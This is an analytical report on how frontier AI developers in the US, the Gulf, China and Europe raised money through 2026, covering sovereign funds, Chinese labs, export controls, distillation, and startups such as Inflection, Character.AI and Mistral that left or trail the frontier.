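Humain made a similar deal with Luma AI, a Californian video-generation company. It led a $900 million funding round, and Luma agreed to become the main customer of a Humain data center, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi’s Humain Backs AI Video Startup Luma at $4 Billion Value* (2025). The Emirati investment in OpenAI may follow the same pattern. 第一财经's *OpenAI即将完成由阿联酋投资方领投的一轮最高规模达300亿美元的融资* (2026) reported, before the parties had signed, that the agreement would give OpenAI more computing power from the UAE. Altman also appeared with Emirati officials in Abu Dhabi to announce a plan to use OpenAI's technology in energy production, so the UAE would get help with its main industry as well as shares in OpenAI.

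GIC's investment in Anthropic came with no announcement of a data center in Singapore. The country has little spare land or power, so it is less likely to ask for a large local data center in return for investing.

### How much they matter to each round

| Round | Known state investment | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, January 2026, $20 billion | $3 billion from Humain, plus MGX | more than 15% |
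| Anthropic, February 2026, $30 billion | under $1 billion from MGX, plus GIC, Temasek and others | about 3% at most for MGX |
| OpenAI, March 2026, $122 billion | MGX's part of a $10 billion slice | about 1% if eight investors paid equally |
| OpenAI, autumn 2026, up to $20 billion | up to $10 billion discussed with UAE funds | up to half |

The figure for Anthropic's February round comes from Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026), which reported the talks two days before the company announced the result. Because GIC led the round, it may have invested much more than MGX, and the state funds' combined share could be well above 3%.

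MGX plans to invest up to $10 billion a year, according to 卜. Anthropic spent nearly that much on computing in the third quarter of 2026. AI companies raised $416.6 billion in the first half of the year, according to figures from the data firm Dealroom cited by Ya Libnan, so MGX at its planned pace would supply little more than 1% of that funding.

When private money was plentiful, the labs could do without any one state fund. Wamda reports that OpenAI's talks with MGX paused in February 2025. The next month, OpenAI announced a $40 billion round led by SoftBank. MGX came back in the autumn and paid a much higher price.

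In autumn 2026 the private investors held back. SoftBank and Coatue were each discussing investing only hundreds of millions of dollars in OpenAI, according to 董. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Has $11 Billion Secured* (2026) adds that OpenAI might also offer shares to wealthy individuals to help reach its goal. Even with the UAE investors, OpenAI fell short of its original target.

Without sovereign wealth funds, OpenAI might have had to lower its valuation again. Its existing owners could easily have absorbed that, but a failed funding round would have alarmed the lenders and landlords who finance its data centers.

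### Anthropic's decision to take Gulf money

Anthropic had reservations about money from the Gulf. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, the lab ruled out Saudi buyers. A Mubadala company bought nearly $500 million of the shares, so Abu Dhabi had a stake in Anthropic before the lab sought Gulf investors.

In July 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei told employees in an internal message that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) describes the leaked message as an ethical reversal. Amodei had argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, and he acknowledged that the investments would enrich dictators. But he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle for running a business, according to The Decoder's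 *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He estimated that the Middle East had at least $100 billion to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it.

Gulf money turned out to be much less necessary than Amodei expected in July 2025, because Anthropic later raised most of its money elsewhere. Private investors led its $13 billion round in September 2025, with QIA as one of many participants, and its 2026 listing alone raised more than $100 billion. Amodei's fear was reasonable at the time, since nobody could count on Anthropic raising that much. Its latest valuation was $61.5 billion, and its annualized revenue was only a few billion dollars.

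In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, Intercept journalist Sam Biddle (2026) accuses Anthropic of a double standard. He points to a May 2026 policy paper in which Anthropic wrote that democracies must lead in AI and warned at length about the Chinese Communist Party, but did not mention that an authoritarian monarchy owned part of the company.

A small stake, particularly one without votes, gives a government little formal control over a lab. Anthropic's founders control most of the votes on general matters, and according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a majority of the directors are elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. If MGX holds ordinary voting shares, a stake of 1% to 2% would give it roughly the same share of the votes. Keeping a stake small and passive also makes an American security review less likely.

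Investors can also apply pressure without voting. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to allow two military uses of Claude, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Fortune (2026) reported that some investors disliked Amodei's hard line, and that the largest investors would have more influence than the roughly 270 others. Amazon's chief executive declined to take Anthropic's side when he met the defense secretary. Anthropic went to court anyway, and in August a judge ruled that the government had retaliated unlawfully (AllMind). If Amazon could not make Anthropic back down with a far larger stake and a contract to supply computing, MGX would have even less chance.

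The objection that the investment enriches an authoritarian government applies even though the stake is small. A holding of 1% or 2% gained $20 billion, which is a lot of money even for Abu Dhabi.

A government that has funded a frontier lab can put pressure on it if the lab will need more of its money next year or runs models in its territory. An unhappy shareholder can only sell, but a host state controls the site, the permits and usually the electricity. No Gulf fund is publicly known to have changed a frontier lab's policies. OpenAI is more exposed to such pressure than Anthropic, because it still has to raise money privately and the same Emirati investors may be supplying both its money and its computing capacity.

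## Chinese developers: state money, parent companies and limited foreign capital

Chinese developers trail the American leaders by some months while spending perhaps a tenth as much. They get their money from a hedge fund, two large internet companies, private investors, the Hong Kong stock market and, in varying amounts, the Chinese state.

### Four ways to pay for a lab

| Developer | Who has paid | Latest known amounts |
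|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | its founder's hedge fund, then outside investors from June 2026 | about $23 billion in two rounds, at a final valuation of $91.7 billion |
| Alibaba | its shopping and cloud businesses | at least $57 billion over three years from 2025 |
| ByteDance | advertising on TikTok and its Chinese apps | about $24 billion of capital spending planned for 2026 |
| Moonshot | private investors | $3.5 billion in July 2026, at a valuation of $35 billion |
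| Zhipu | private investors and city governments, then a listing | about $560 million from its January 2026 listing |
| MiniMax | private investors, then a listing | about $620 million from its January 2026 listing |

The table converts yuan at November's rate of 6.7 to the dollar.

DeepSeek had no outside investors for its first three years. Liang Wenfeng funded it with profits from the hedge fund High-Flyer, which had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their sale in 2022. Bloomberg estimated that High-Flyer could have earned more than $700 million in 2025, about a sixth of what Anthropic spent on research computing that year.

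In June 2026 DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion. According to China Money Network's *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China’s AI IPO Rush* (2026), it needed the funding round partly to keep researchers whom rivals were recruiting, because stock options are easier to value once outsiders have set a price. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that Liang put in a controlling share of the money. Commercial investors agreed to have no voting rights and not to sell for five years, while the state-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund got voting rights and could sell at any time.

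A luggage maker disclosed in a stock exchange filing that a fund it had invested in paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265% of DeepSeek, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026). That price values the lab at 351 billion yuan, or about $52 billion (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars).

The second round was twice as large. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that it raised about 105.5 billion yuan ($15.7 billion) at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, including the new money. The internet company Tencent and funds backed by the battery maker CATL each supplied 9.6%. State-owned China Mobile and an entity under the state-controlled broker Citic Securities each supplied 7.7%, so at least 15% of the round, about $2.4 billion, came through state-controlled companies.

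Moonshot sought $1 billion to $2 billion in July and raised $3.5 billion, according to *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline figure is also in Singapore dollars. It gave up about a tenth of the company. Its valuation had risen roughly sevenfold in the six months to June, according to Dina's *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months* (2026). Raising the same sum at the earlier valuation would have meant giving up nearly half the company. Moonshot then opened another round at a $50 billion valuation, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026).

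*China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) reports that Moonshot's annual recurring revenue was only $300 million in June. Investors therefore valued the company at about 117 times revenue, compared with about 22 times for Anthropic at its listing. They were willing to fund Moonshot, but Anthropic raised 34 times as much money by selling a similar share of itself.

Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, has the closest ties to local government. In 2025, funds owned by Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu and Shanghai invested at least 2.8 billion yuan in it, about three quarters of what its listing later raised. Zhipu lost 2.4 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 on revenue of 191 million. MiniMax lost $512 million in the first nine months of that year on revenue of $53 million, though part of the loss was a revaluation of investors' shares. At its latest reported rate, OpenAI makes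 an operating loss of $512 million in under four days. Investors have valued Zhipu highly since its listing, and by June 2026 it was worth $80 billion.

Alibaba and ByteDance resemble Alphabet and Meta, on a smaller scale. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and its chief executive, Eddie Wu, later said this might be too little. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned 160 billion yuan of capital spending for 2026. Its 2025 profit was reportedly about $50 billion, enough to cover that spending twice. Alibaba also invested in Moonshot in 2024, paying partly in credits for its own cloud, as Microsoft and Amazon had done in earlier cloud-for-equity deals.

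### What the state provides

Beijing and local governments support AI in four main ways, and nobody publishes a reliable total.

Guidance funds are state investment funds that put in the first money and invite companies and private investors to add more. The national AI fund that bought into DeepSeek has 60 billion yuan, or about $9 billion. A venture capital guidance fund that covers many technologies besides AI started in December 2025 with 100 billion yuan from the central government. It is meant to attract a total of about 1 trillion yuan over 20 years.

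State banks lend on a larger scale. Bank of China promised the AI industry 1 trillion yuan of finance over five years, about $30 billion a year. That covers chipmakers, robot companies and data centers as well as labs, and borrowers must repay the loans, so a young lab with no profits gets little direct benefit. But the companies that rent computing power to it can borrow more cheaply.

Computing vouchers let a company pay part of its computing bill with public money. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of them in 2025 and Shenzhen up to 500 million a year. Shanghai's program would cover less than a day of Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill. The vouchers help startups that adapt existing models, but they're far too small to pay for a frontier lab.

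Some provinces have cut electricity bills by up to half for data centers that use Chinese chips, which need more power than Nvidia's for the same work. Epoch AI estimates that running costs make up only about a tenth of a data center's yearly cost, so halving the power bill would save at most about 5% of the total. The subsidy does more to offset the chips' extra power use than to give their users an advantage over American labs.

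Bank of America estimated in 2025 that China's AI capital spending that year would reach 600 billion to 700 billion yuan, with more than half, about 400 billion, coming from government. Much of that money went into public computing centers and chip production, so the estimate is a poor guide to the budgets of particular labs.

### Ten times less money, some months behind

Chinese labs don't publish their computing bills, but their fundraising limits what they could have spent.

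| Chinese developer | Yearly spending it could support | American comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | $24 billion planned for 2026 | Alphabet, about $200 billion | 8 |
| Alibaba | $19 billion, a third of its three-year promise | Alphabet, about $200 billion | 11 |
| DeepSeek | $7.7 billion if its two rounds last three years | Anthropic, about $40 billion of computing | 5 |
| Moonshot | $3.5 billion if its July round lasts one year | Anthropic, about $40 billion of computing | 11 |

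The last two rows make the Chinese labs look better funded than they were, because neither had this money when it built the models that attracted the investment. Much of Anthropic's bill, however, pays for serving customers, which took about 40% of its computing budget in 2025. Moonshot has far fewer customers and releases its models for others to run, so the gap in research computing is smaller than the gap in the table.

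A tenfold gap can be turned into time. With the leaders' computing budgets growing three- to fourfold a year, a lab with a tenth of their budget is spending what they spent

log 10 / log 4 ≈ 1.7 years to log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

earlier. If money alone decided the ranking, Moonshot would be about two years behind.

The best Chinese models are fairly close to the leading American ones, though the size of the gap depends on the measure. Moonshot said in July that Kimi K3 trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, but in a simulated break-in run by government evaluators that month, it got only about 60% as far as the leading American models. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October, and by 3 December it led all models with downloadable weights on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max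 in November, and Bloomberg reported the company's claim to rival OpenAI and Anthropic.

Chinese models tend to look closest to the leading models on short questions and furthest behind on long, unfamiliar tasks. Even allowing for that weakness, Moonshot has somehow made up for a spending gap of a year or more.

### Efficiency, imitation or hidden computing?

In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model had used 2,048 Nvidia chips, which would have cost about $5.6 million to rent for the run. The model activates only a small part of itself for each word, which saves computing. Chinese labs have kept improving such designs. In November 2026, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Zhipu says a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion parameters, according to a Reuters report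 carried by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

But American labs can use the methods that DeepSeek and Moonshot publish while keeping their own methods secret. Efficiency would explain the narrow gap only if Chinese labs were more efficient than American ones. Scarce chips give them more reason to be, but nobody has shown that they are anywhere near ten times as efficient.

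There is better evidence for imitation through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic said in September that it suspected nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude were part of distillation campaigns, and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, according to *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (陳威睿, 2026). Distillation can be useful with far fewer exchanges. DeepSeek trained its small reasoning models in January 2025 on 800,000 examples, most of them written by its own larger model.

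OpenAI and Anthropic have made distillation harder in the past few months, which provides a rough test of how much Chinese labs depend on it. Zhipu missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, and one of Reuters' sources partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards. 陳威睿 reports that Moonshot has begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. In July, Moonshot had denied that K3 owed its performance to distillation and credited its own design. Zhipu's delay could have many causes, and the sources are anonymous. Still, Moonshot's switch suggests that it depends on other companies' outputs, since it would otherwise have little reason to seek new models to distill.

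Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, estimates that a frontier training run costs about $1.5 billion in 2026, and that a lab can reach the previous frontier for about a fortieth as much by further training and distilling an open model. The $1.5 billion figure is well above Epoch AI's estimates. At $500 million, which is closer to them, a frontier run would still cost about 13 times as much as following this way, enough to cover a tenfold gap. The saving applies only to final runs, though, which are a minority of research spending, and the lab still ends up behind the leaders.

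The third possibility is that Chinese labs use more computing power than outsiders can see. They have rented Nvidia chips abroad, which estimates based on chips inside China miss. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that these overseas chips were decisive for Moonshot's K3. A White House official accused Moonshot of training the model on restricted chips.

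Hidden computing could explain how Moonshot got enough chips, but not how it kept up with so little money, because it still had to pay to rent them. Moonshot recently cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Anthropic spends that much on computing in a day and a half. Moonshot would have needed dozens of deals that size to match three months of Anthropic's spending, and it hadn't raised enough to pay for them. The main exception would be computing covered by credits from a cloud company that owns shares in Moonshot.

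Imitation therefore probably accounts for most of the saving, and overseas chips let the labs use what they learned. The saving from imitation would shrink if American developers protected their outputs better, and it would disappear for any lab that reached the frontier.

### Chips bind before capital

Moonshot and DeepSeek both raised about twice as much this year as they first sought. They have had much more trouble getting computing power than raising money. Tencent, which is richer than either, spent less than planned in 2025 because it couldn't get enough chips.

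Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required a licence before Chinese companies can use more than the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips in foreign data centers. That's a little over a third of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3 two years ago. Existing operators have 90 days to apply. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. In that case, Kimi K4 might not arrive until mid-2027. One of 陳威睿's sources doubts that computing inside China could make up for the loss.

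Chinese hardware is improving. Matsuoka describes LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen that ranked first in the world this year and uses 40,960 Huawei-designed processors and Chinese-made memory. But it gains much less speed than American machines do from the low-precision arithmetic used in AI, and Matsuoka places it a few years behind. Matsuoka also notes that domestic memory protects Chinese buyers from the worldwide rise in memory prices.

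If the United States lifted its controls, money would soon become the limit for the independent labs. At the price per gigawatt that Epoch AI gives, DeepSeek's two rounds would pay for about 0.6 gigawatts of data center, and Moonshot's July round for less than 0.1 gigawatts. Alibaba and ByteDance could buy several times more. The controls therefore hide the independent labs' shortage of money, and they do the most damage to the companies that could otherwise afford to catch up.

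### Beijing's limits on foreign money

China has also been restricting the capital its labs can accept. Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, and other regulators told several private companies to refuse American money in funding rounds unless the government approved it. Reuters' *China to curb US investment in tech companies, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) names Moonshot and StepFun among them and says regulators had decided on similar restrictions for ByteDance. No Chinese official confirmed the report, according to The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms*.

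Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a startup registered in Singapore, prompted Beijing to move against US funding of Chinese tech firms, according to The Decoder's *China moves to block tech firms from taking US money*. Beijing investigated whether the deal had broken its rules on foreign investment and technology exports, and eventually blocked it. Rules in force since 1 June let the authorities review transfers of capital, technology and staff abroad, according to China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026). In October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including language models. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the controls would not apply to selling access through a website or app.

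Regulators have also turned against the "red-chip" structure, through which Chinese technology companies raised foreign money for years. Founders set up a holding company offshore, often in the Cayman Islands, and foreigners bought its shares while the business stayed in China. *China red-chip crackdown forces IPO hopefuls to rethink offshore listings* (Li, 2026) reports that closer scrutiny is forcing companies to dismantle these structures. Moonshot is dissolving its Cayman company before it lists, according to *Moonshot AI löst vor dem Börsengang die Cayman-Holding auf* (Seyfferth, 2026).

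Foreigners can still buy shares in Hong Kong, where Moonshot has considered raising $5 billion with the help of Western banks. *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* (Constantin, 2026) notes that American export controls restricted chips but not capital, although the US government separately limits American investment in Chinese AI. A listing suits the Chinese government better than a private round because it requires approval from China's securities regulator and gives foreign buyers small holdings in a mainland company instead of a negotiated stake and access to its managers.

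So far the limits on foreign capital have delayed the labs' funding more than they have reduced it. Moonshot had to reorganise, but it closed its oversubscribed July round three months after the reported instruction. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the company considered listing in Shanghai as well as Hong Kong, partly because the queue in Hong Kong was long. The restrictions would hurt more if domestic investors lost interest, because the labs would then have fewer other sources of capital.

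### Is Chinese money steadier?

Matsuoka argues that Western AI companies depend on the confidence of shareholders and lenders, so they must cut back after a disappointment, while China finances its buildout through industrial policy and can keep building for a decade. The precedent is Huawei, which used patient state-backed finance and low prices to win telephone networks across much of the world. The troubles of OpenAI and Oracle this autumn fit the argument about Western companies well.

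The description of Chinese AI as state-funded fits chip factories and public computing centers better than it fits the labs. Moonshot's valuation rose sharply after it released good models, as an American startup's would. DeepSeek's second round was due to close in August but ran late because investors hesitated over the price, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Considers Doubling Funding Round to $15 Billion* (2026). Zhipu and MiniMax depend on the stock market. In DeepSeek's June round, the private investors promised to stay for five years, while the state fund kept its right to leave.

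State money can also run out. Local governments supply a large part of the guidance funds' capital, and they have lost much of their income from land sales since the property slump began in 2021. Many state funds also won't wait indefinitely for a return, and make founders promise to buy back the funds' shares if the company fails to list by a deadline. Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed chip company that Beijing once treated as a national champion, defaulted on its bonds in 2020.

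China has not yet faced a serious fall in enthusiasm for AI, so the claim has not had its most important test. In a slump, Alibaba and ByteDance could keep paying for AI from their profits, as Google and Meta did after their setbacks. DeepSeek has a founder in control, a large reserve of new money and state-controlled shareholders who might be told to help. Moonshot has only whatever it has saved. If the state rescued a lab, it would probably choose one it considered a national champion, and other labs would need private investors as much as any lab in California does.

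## Mistral and the labs that left the frontier

Nearly all the developers described so far are still competing. Judging whether financing helped them survive requires comparing them with labs that failed, which may have raised just as much money. Cen and colleagues began their map of the industry with 36 model developers, including some that later gave up. Only about five are now at or near the frontier, although many of the others, such as the data company Snowflake, were never serious contenders.

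Within five months in 2024, three well-funded American startups gave up developing large models independently. In each case, a much larger company hired the founders and paid to license the technology but did not buy the startup.

| | Inflection | Adept | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the deal | March 2024 | June 2024 | August 2024 |
| Money raised before it | over $1.5 billion | over $410 million | $193 million |
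| Who hired the founders | Microsoft | Amazon | Google |
| Payment | about $650 million | not published | $2.7 billion |
| Staff who moved | most of 70 | about two thirds | about a fifth |

### Inflection had money but few users

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in 2022 with the researcher Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. Its free chatbot, Pi, was meant to be a friendly companion. *Why Microsoft’s surprise deal with $4 billion startup Inflection* (Robison, 2024) reports that Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023, and Bloomberg's *Inflection AI Plans Pivot After Most Employees Go to Microsoft* (2024) puts the company's total funding at more than $1.5 billion.

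Microsoft agreed to pay $620 million for a non-exclusive licence and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff*. Inflection's investors got back $1.10 or $1.50 for each dollar invested, and *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* reports that some of this came from cash the company still had. Repaying $1.5 billion at the lower rate would have taken $1.65 billion, which is $1 billion more than Microsoft paid. The real sum may have been smaller, because Microsoft was itself an investor, but Inflection had not run out of money. Verdict reports that it also had spare computing power after the staff left.

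The British competition authority (CMA) reviewed and cleared the deal in *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). Inflection lacked users. Its chatbot, Pi, ranked tenth of 14 chatbots by British web visits in February 2024, and its traffic barely grew that spring while many competitors' traffic rose. Inflection's model was not obviously the problem, since it scored about as well as many competitors' models on common tests and took less computing to train than some of them.

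Microsoft told the CMA that Pi had too few users for subscriptions to pay for new models. Microsoft wanted the deal cleared, so it had a reason to make Inflection look weak, but the web figures support the claim.

According to GeekWire, Hoffman said the consumer business would take "years and years" to develop and that selling model access to software developers was the better opportunity for a startup. At Microsoft, Suleyman could work on consumer products without having to prove the business model right away. Inflection could have spent its remaining cash on another model, but it would then have needed to ask investors for more with little to show them. Bolton and Scharfstein's theory predicts that investors stop funding a company at that point, and Inflection's founders left before the company reached it.

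### Adept and Character.AI

Adept built models that operate office software for users. It had raised over $410 million, according to Reuters' *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024). When Amazon hired its chief executive, David Luan, and several other founders, Adept said its original plan would have meant "spending significant attention on fundraising for our foundation models", as PYMNTS reports. *Amazon Onboards Adept* reports that Adept had found the cost of building models unsustainable. Amazon also licensed Adept's agent technology, its models and a few datasets, according to Maginative's *Amazon Hires Adept AI Founders, Licenses Their Tech*.

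This is Adept's own account, and a company would rather blame the price of computing than a lack of customers. But Adept did not say that investors had refused. It complained specifically that raising the money would have taken too much of its attention, which is a problem that a lab inside Alphabet or Meta doesn't have.

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 to start Character.AI, and about 20 million people a month came to chat with its fictional characters. In August 2023 the podcast 20VC titled an interview with Shazeer *Spending $2M to Train a Single AI Model* (2023). At that price, the $193 million Character.AI raised would have paid to train nearly a hundred models, but training was only one of its costs. Victor and Clark reported in *Character.AI in Talks to Raise Funding as Meta Platforms Tests Rival* that, four months after announcing a $150 million round, the company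 was already discussing another, which could help it serve its growing audience.

A year later Google paid Character.AI $2.7 billion for a licence and rehired both founders. The company stopped developing its own large models and turned to open ones such as Meta's Llama. Its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, said frontier training had become "extremely difficult to finance on even a very large start-up budget", according to Benzinga.

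Character.AI earned little from its users. Sacra's *Character.AI Loses Proprietary Model Control* puts annualized revenue at about $30 million in July 2025, or roughly $1.50 a year per user if it still had 20 million users. Running the chatbots cost millions of dollars a month, which used up the money the company would have needed to build a new model.

The terms of the deal were also attractive. Investors received about two and a half times the share price of the last funding round, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*. Capital Brief reports that the remaining company had enough money for another 18 months. Google paid 14 times what investors had put into Character.AI since its founding. Shazeer could immediately use Google's own chips and reach its billions of users, so he was probably worth more to Google than to a startup that still had to pay for both.

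### Money, customers or talent?

None of the three startups published the expected cost of its next model, but Suleyman later gave an idea of the scale. In late 2024 he expected only three or four labs to be able to afford a training run of 10^27 calculations, as Patel reports in *Microsoft AI chief Mustafa Suleyman*. An Nvidia H100, the standard chip at the time, manages about 4 × 10^14 calculations a second in training, so such a run needs

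10^27 / (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 690 million chip-hours

At a rental price of $2 an hour, that is $1.4 billion. A run of that size would have used up nearly everything Inflection had ever raised, and it would have cost more than three times what Adept had raised and seven times what Character.AI had. The next models would have been smaller, but the startups also had to plan for later ones. Even at Microsoft, Suleyman intended to build smaller models and leave the largest runs to OpenAI.

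Inflection, Character.AI and Adept all had business problems before they lost their talent. Inflection still had cash but too few customers. Character.AI had an audience that paid almost nothing, and Adept gave up when it saw how much more money it would have to raise. None had enough revenue to pay for its next model, so each would have depended on investors' patience for years.

Anthropic was in a similar position in 2023, with large losses and little revenue. But Amazon and Google promised it up to $6.55 billion that year, more than four times what Inflection had raised in total, and it sold its models to businesses that paid by usage. Because Anthropic had both more money and better customers, the comparison can't show which mattered more.

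A startup with a fair chance of success might have accepted the same offer, because its founders could get far more computing power by joining a large company and its investors could get their money back at once. The exits therefore don't show that the startups were about to fail.

### Mistral's rounds and its loan

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023 by three former researchers from DeepMind and Meta, stayed independent, though it is not known to have turned down an offer of this kind. It raised €105 million in June 2023, €385 million that December, €600 million in June 2024, €1.7 billion in September 2025 and €3 billion in September 2026, according to Orrick (2026), the law firm that advised it. These rounds total about €5.8 billion, or $6.8 billion at the exchange rate of the 2025 round.

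ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, led the 2025 round. It invested €1.3 billion for about 11% of Mistral, which was valued at €11.7 billion including the new money, according to Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025). ASML sells its machines to chip factories, not AI labs, so its investment was not circular in the way Amazon's first deal with Anthropic was.

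Mistral raised €3 billion in 2026 in a round led by Samsung, at a valuation of more than €21 billion, so it again gave up about 14% of the company. Private investors such as BlackRock took part alongside the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the French state investment bank Bpifrance, as Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026) reports. The European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund was a co-lead, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (2026). European governments want an AI supplier that the US government can't cut off, which gives Mistral a source of money that Inflection never had.

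In March 2026, Mistral also borrowed $830 million for a data center. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, the loan would pay for about 22 megawatts, compared with more than a gigawatt in Anthropic's chip lease. All the equity Mistral has raised, plus the loan, would pay for about ten weeks of Anthropic's computing at its third-quarter rate.

The difference in revenue is just as large. Asplund estimates in *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI* that Mistral's annualized revenue reached $400 million in January 2026, about 20 times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic took in $400 million about every two days in the third quarter.

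### How far behind is Mistral?

Mistral started close to the frontier. In February 2024 it ranked its new model, Mistral Large, second to GPT-4 among models that software developers could pay to use. It had raised less than €500 million by then.

In October 2026 Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, The Next Web reported. A model's size is a poor guide to its ability, though, and Large 4 ranks behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis's index. Kimi K3.1 Pro in turn trails the American leaders.

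Money doesn't fully explain why Mistral trails Moonshot. Moonshot's July round was about the same size as Mistral's in September, and Moonshot has had more trouble getting chips. Distillation may account for part of Moonshot's lead, but Mistral could have narrowed the gap by studying the methods Chinese labs publish.

Mistral can probably sustain a business selling European companies and governments control over the AI they use. Customers can choose the region where Mistral processes their data, and they can run its open models on their own machines. A ministry that needs to keep its files in the country may accept a model a year behind the best.

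Mistral has competition even for customers who want control over their own systems. Google sells a version of Gemini that runs on a customer's premises, according to Sacra. These customers can also download a stronger Chinese model for free, though many European governments would hesitate to use one. Mistral therefore has to offer better support and be more trusted, and its models need to be good enough that customers don't give up much by choosing them.

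Mistral would need much more money to catch up. Spread over three years, its September round provides about €1 billion a year, while OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, before its budget tripled. Another year of twentyfold revenue growth would change that, but few companies grow that fast twice.

### New labs with billions and no revenue

Investors kept funding new labs after the exits of 2024, and first rounds got bigger. Ilya Sutskever raised about $3 billion for Safe Superintelligence, which aims to build a safe superintelligent system before selling anything else. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines in July 2025, when the company had no product. Reflection AI, founded by two former DeepMind researchers, raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open American models.

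None of them is among the frontier developers of December 2026. Two of them also lost senior people while they still had plenty of money. Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, left for Meta in mid-2025. One Thinking Machines co-founder went to Meta that October, and two more returned to OpenAI in January 2026, three months after Thinking Machines released its first product, a service for adapting existing models. Even a well-funded young lab can lose people to competitors with more computing power and more valuable shares.

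A lab can try for the frontier with $2 billion, but the money won't last long. Suppose the lab spends $500 million in its first year and its spending triples each year, as OpenAI's computing bill has. It will have spent the $2 billion by the end of the second year, and the third year will cost $4.5 billion. Starting with $4 billion instead would keep it going for only about five more months. The lab therefore needs either fast-growing revenue or a much richer backer by its third year.

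xAI reached the top three after about $6 billion of capital spending, but far higher spending since then has not kept it there. Mistral got near the frontier for much less in 2024, because the leaders were spending much less then.

| Developer | Money raised | Main source | Latest position | Apparent cause of exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about $260 billion | private investors, cloud companies, stock market | at the frontier | none |
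| OpenAI | about $173 billion promised since March 2025 | SoftBank, Amazon, Nvidia | at the frontier | none |
| Google DeepMind | funded internally | Alphabet's profits | at the frontier | none |
| Meta | funded internally | advertising profits and debt | near the frontier | none |
| xAI | about $40 billion before its sale to SpaceX | outside investors, then SpaceX | near the frontier | none |
| DeepSeek | about $23 billion | founder's hedge fund, then outside investors | some months behind | none |
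| Moonshot | $3.5 billion in July 2026 | private investors | some months behind | none |
| Mistral | about $6.8 billion, plus an $830 million loan | ASML, Samsung, venture and public funds | behind Moonshot, strongest in Europe | still developing models |
| Safe Superintelligence | about $3 billion by April 2025 | venture investors | not at the frontier | has not entered |
| Thinking Machines | $2 billion in July 2025 | venture investors | not at the frontier | has not entered |
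| Reflection AI | $2 billion in October 2025 | Nvidia and venture investors | not at the frontier | has not entered |
| Inflection | over $1.5 billion | Microsoft, Nvidia and venture investors | turned to business customers in 2024 | too few users to pay for new models |
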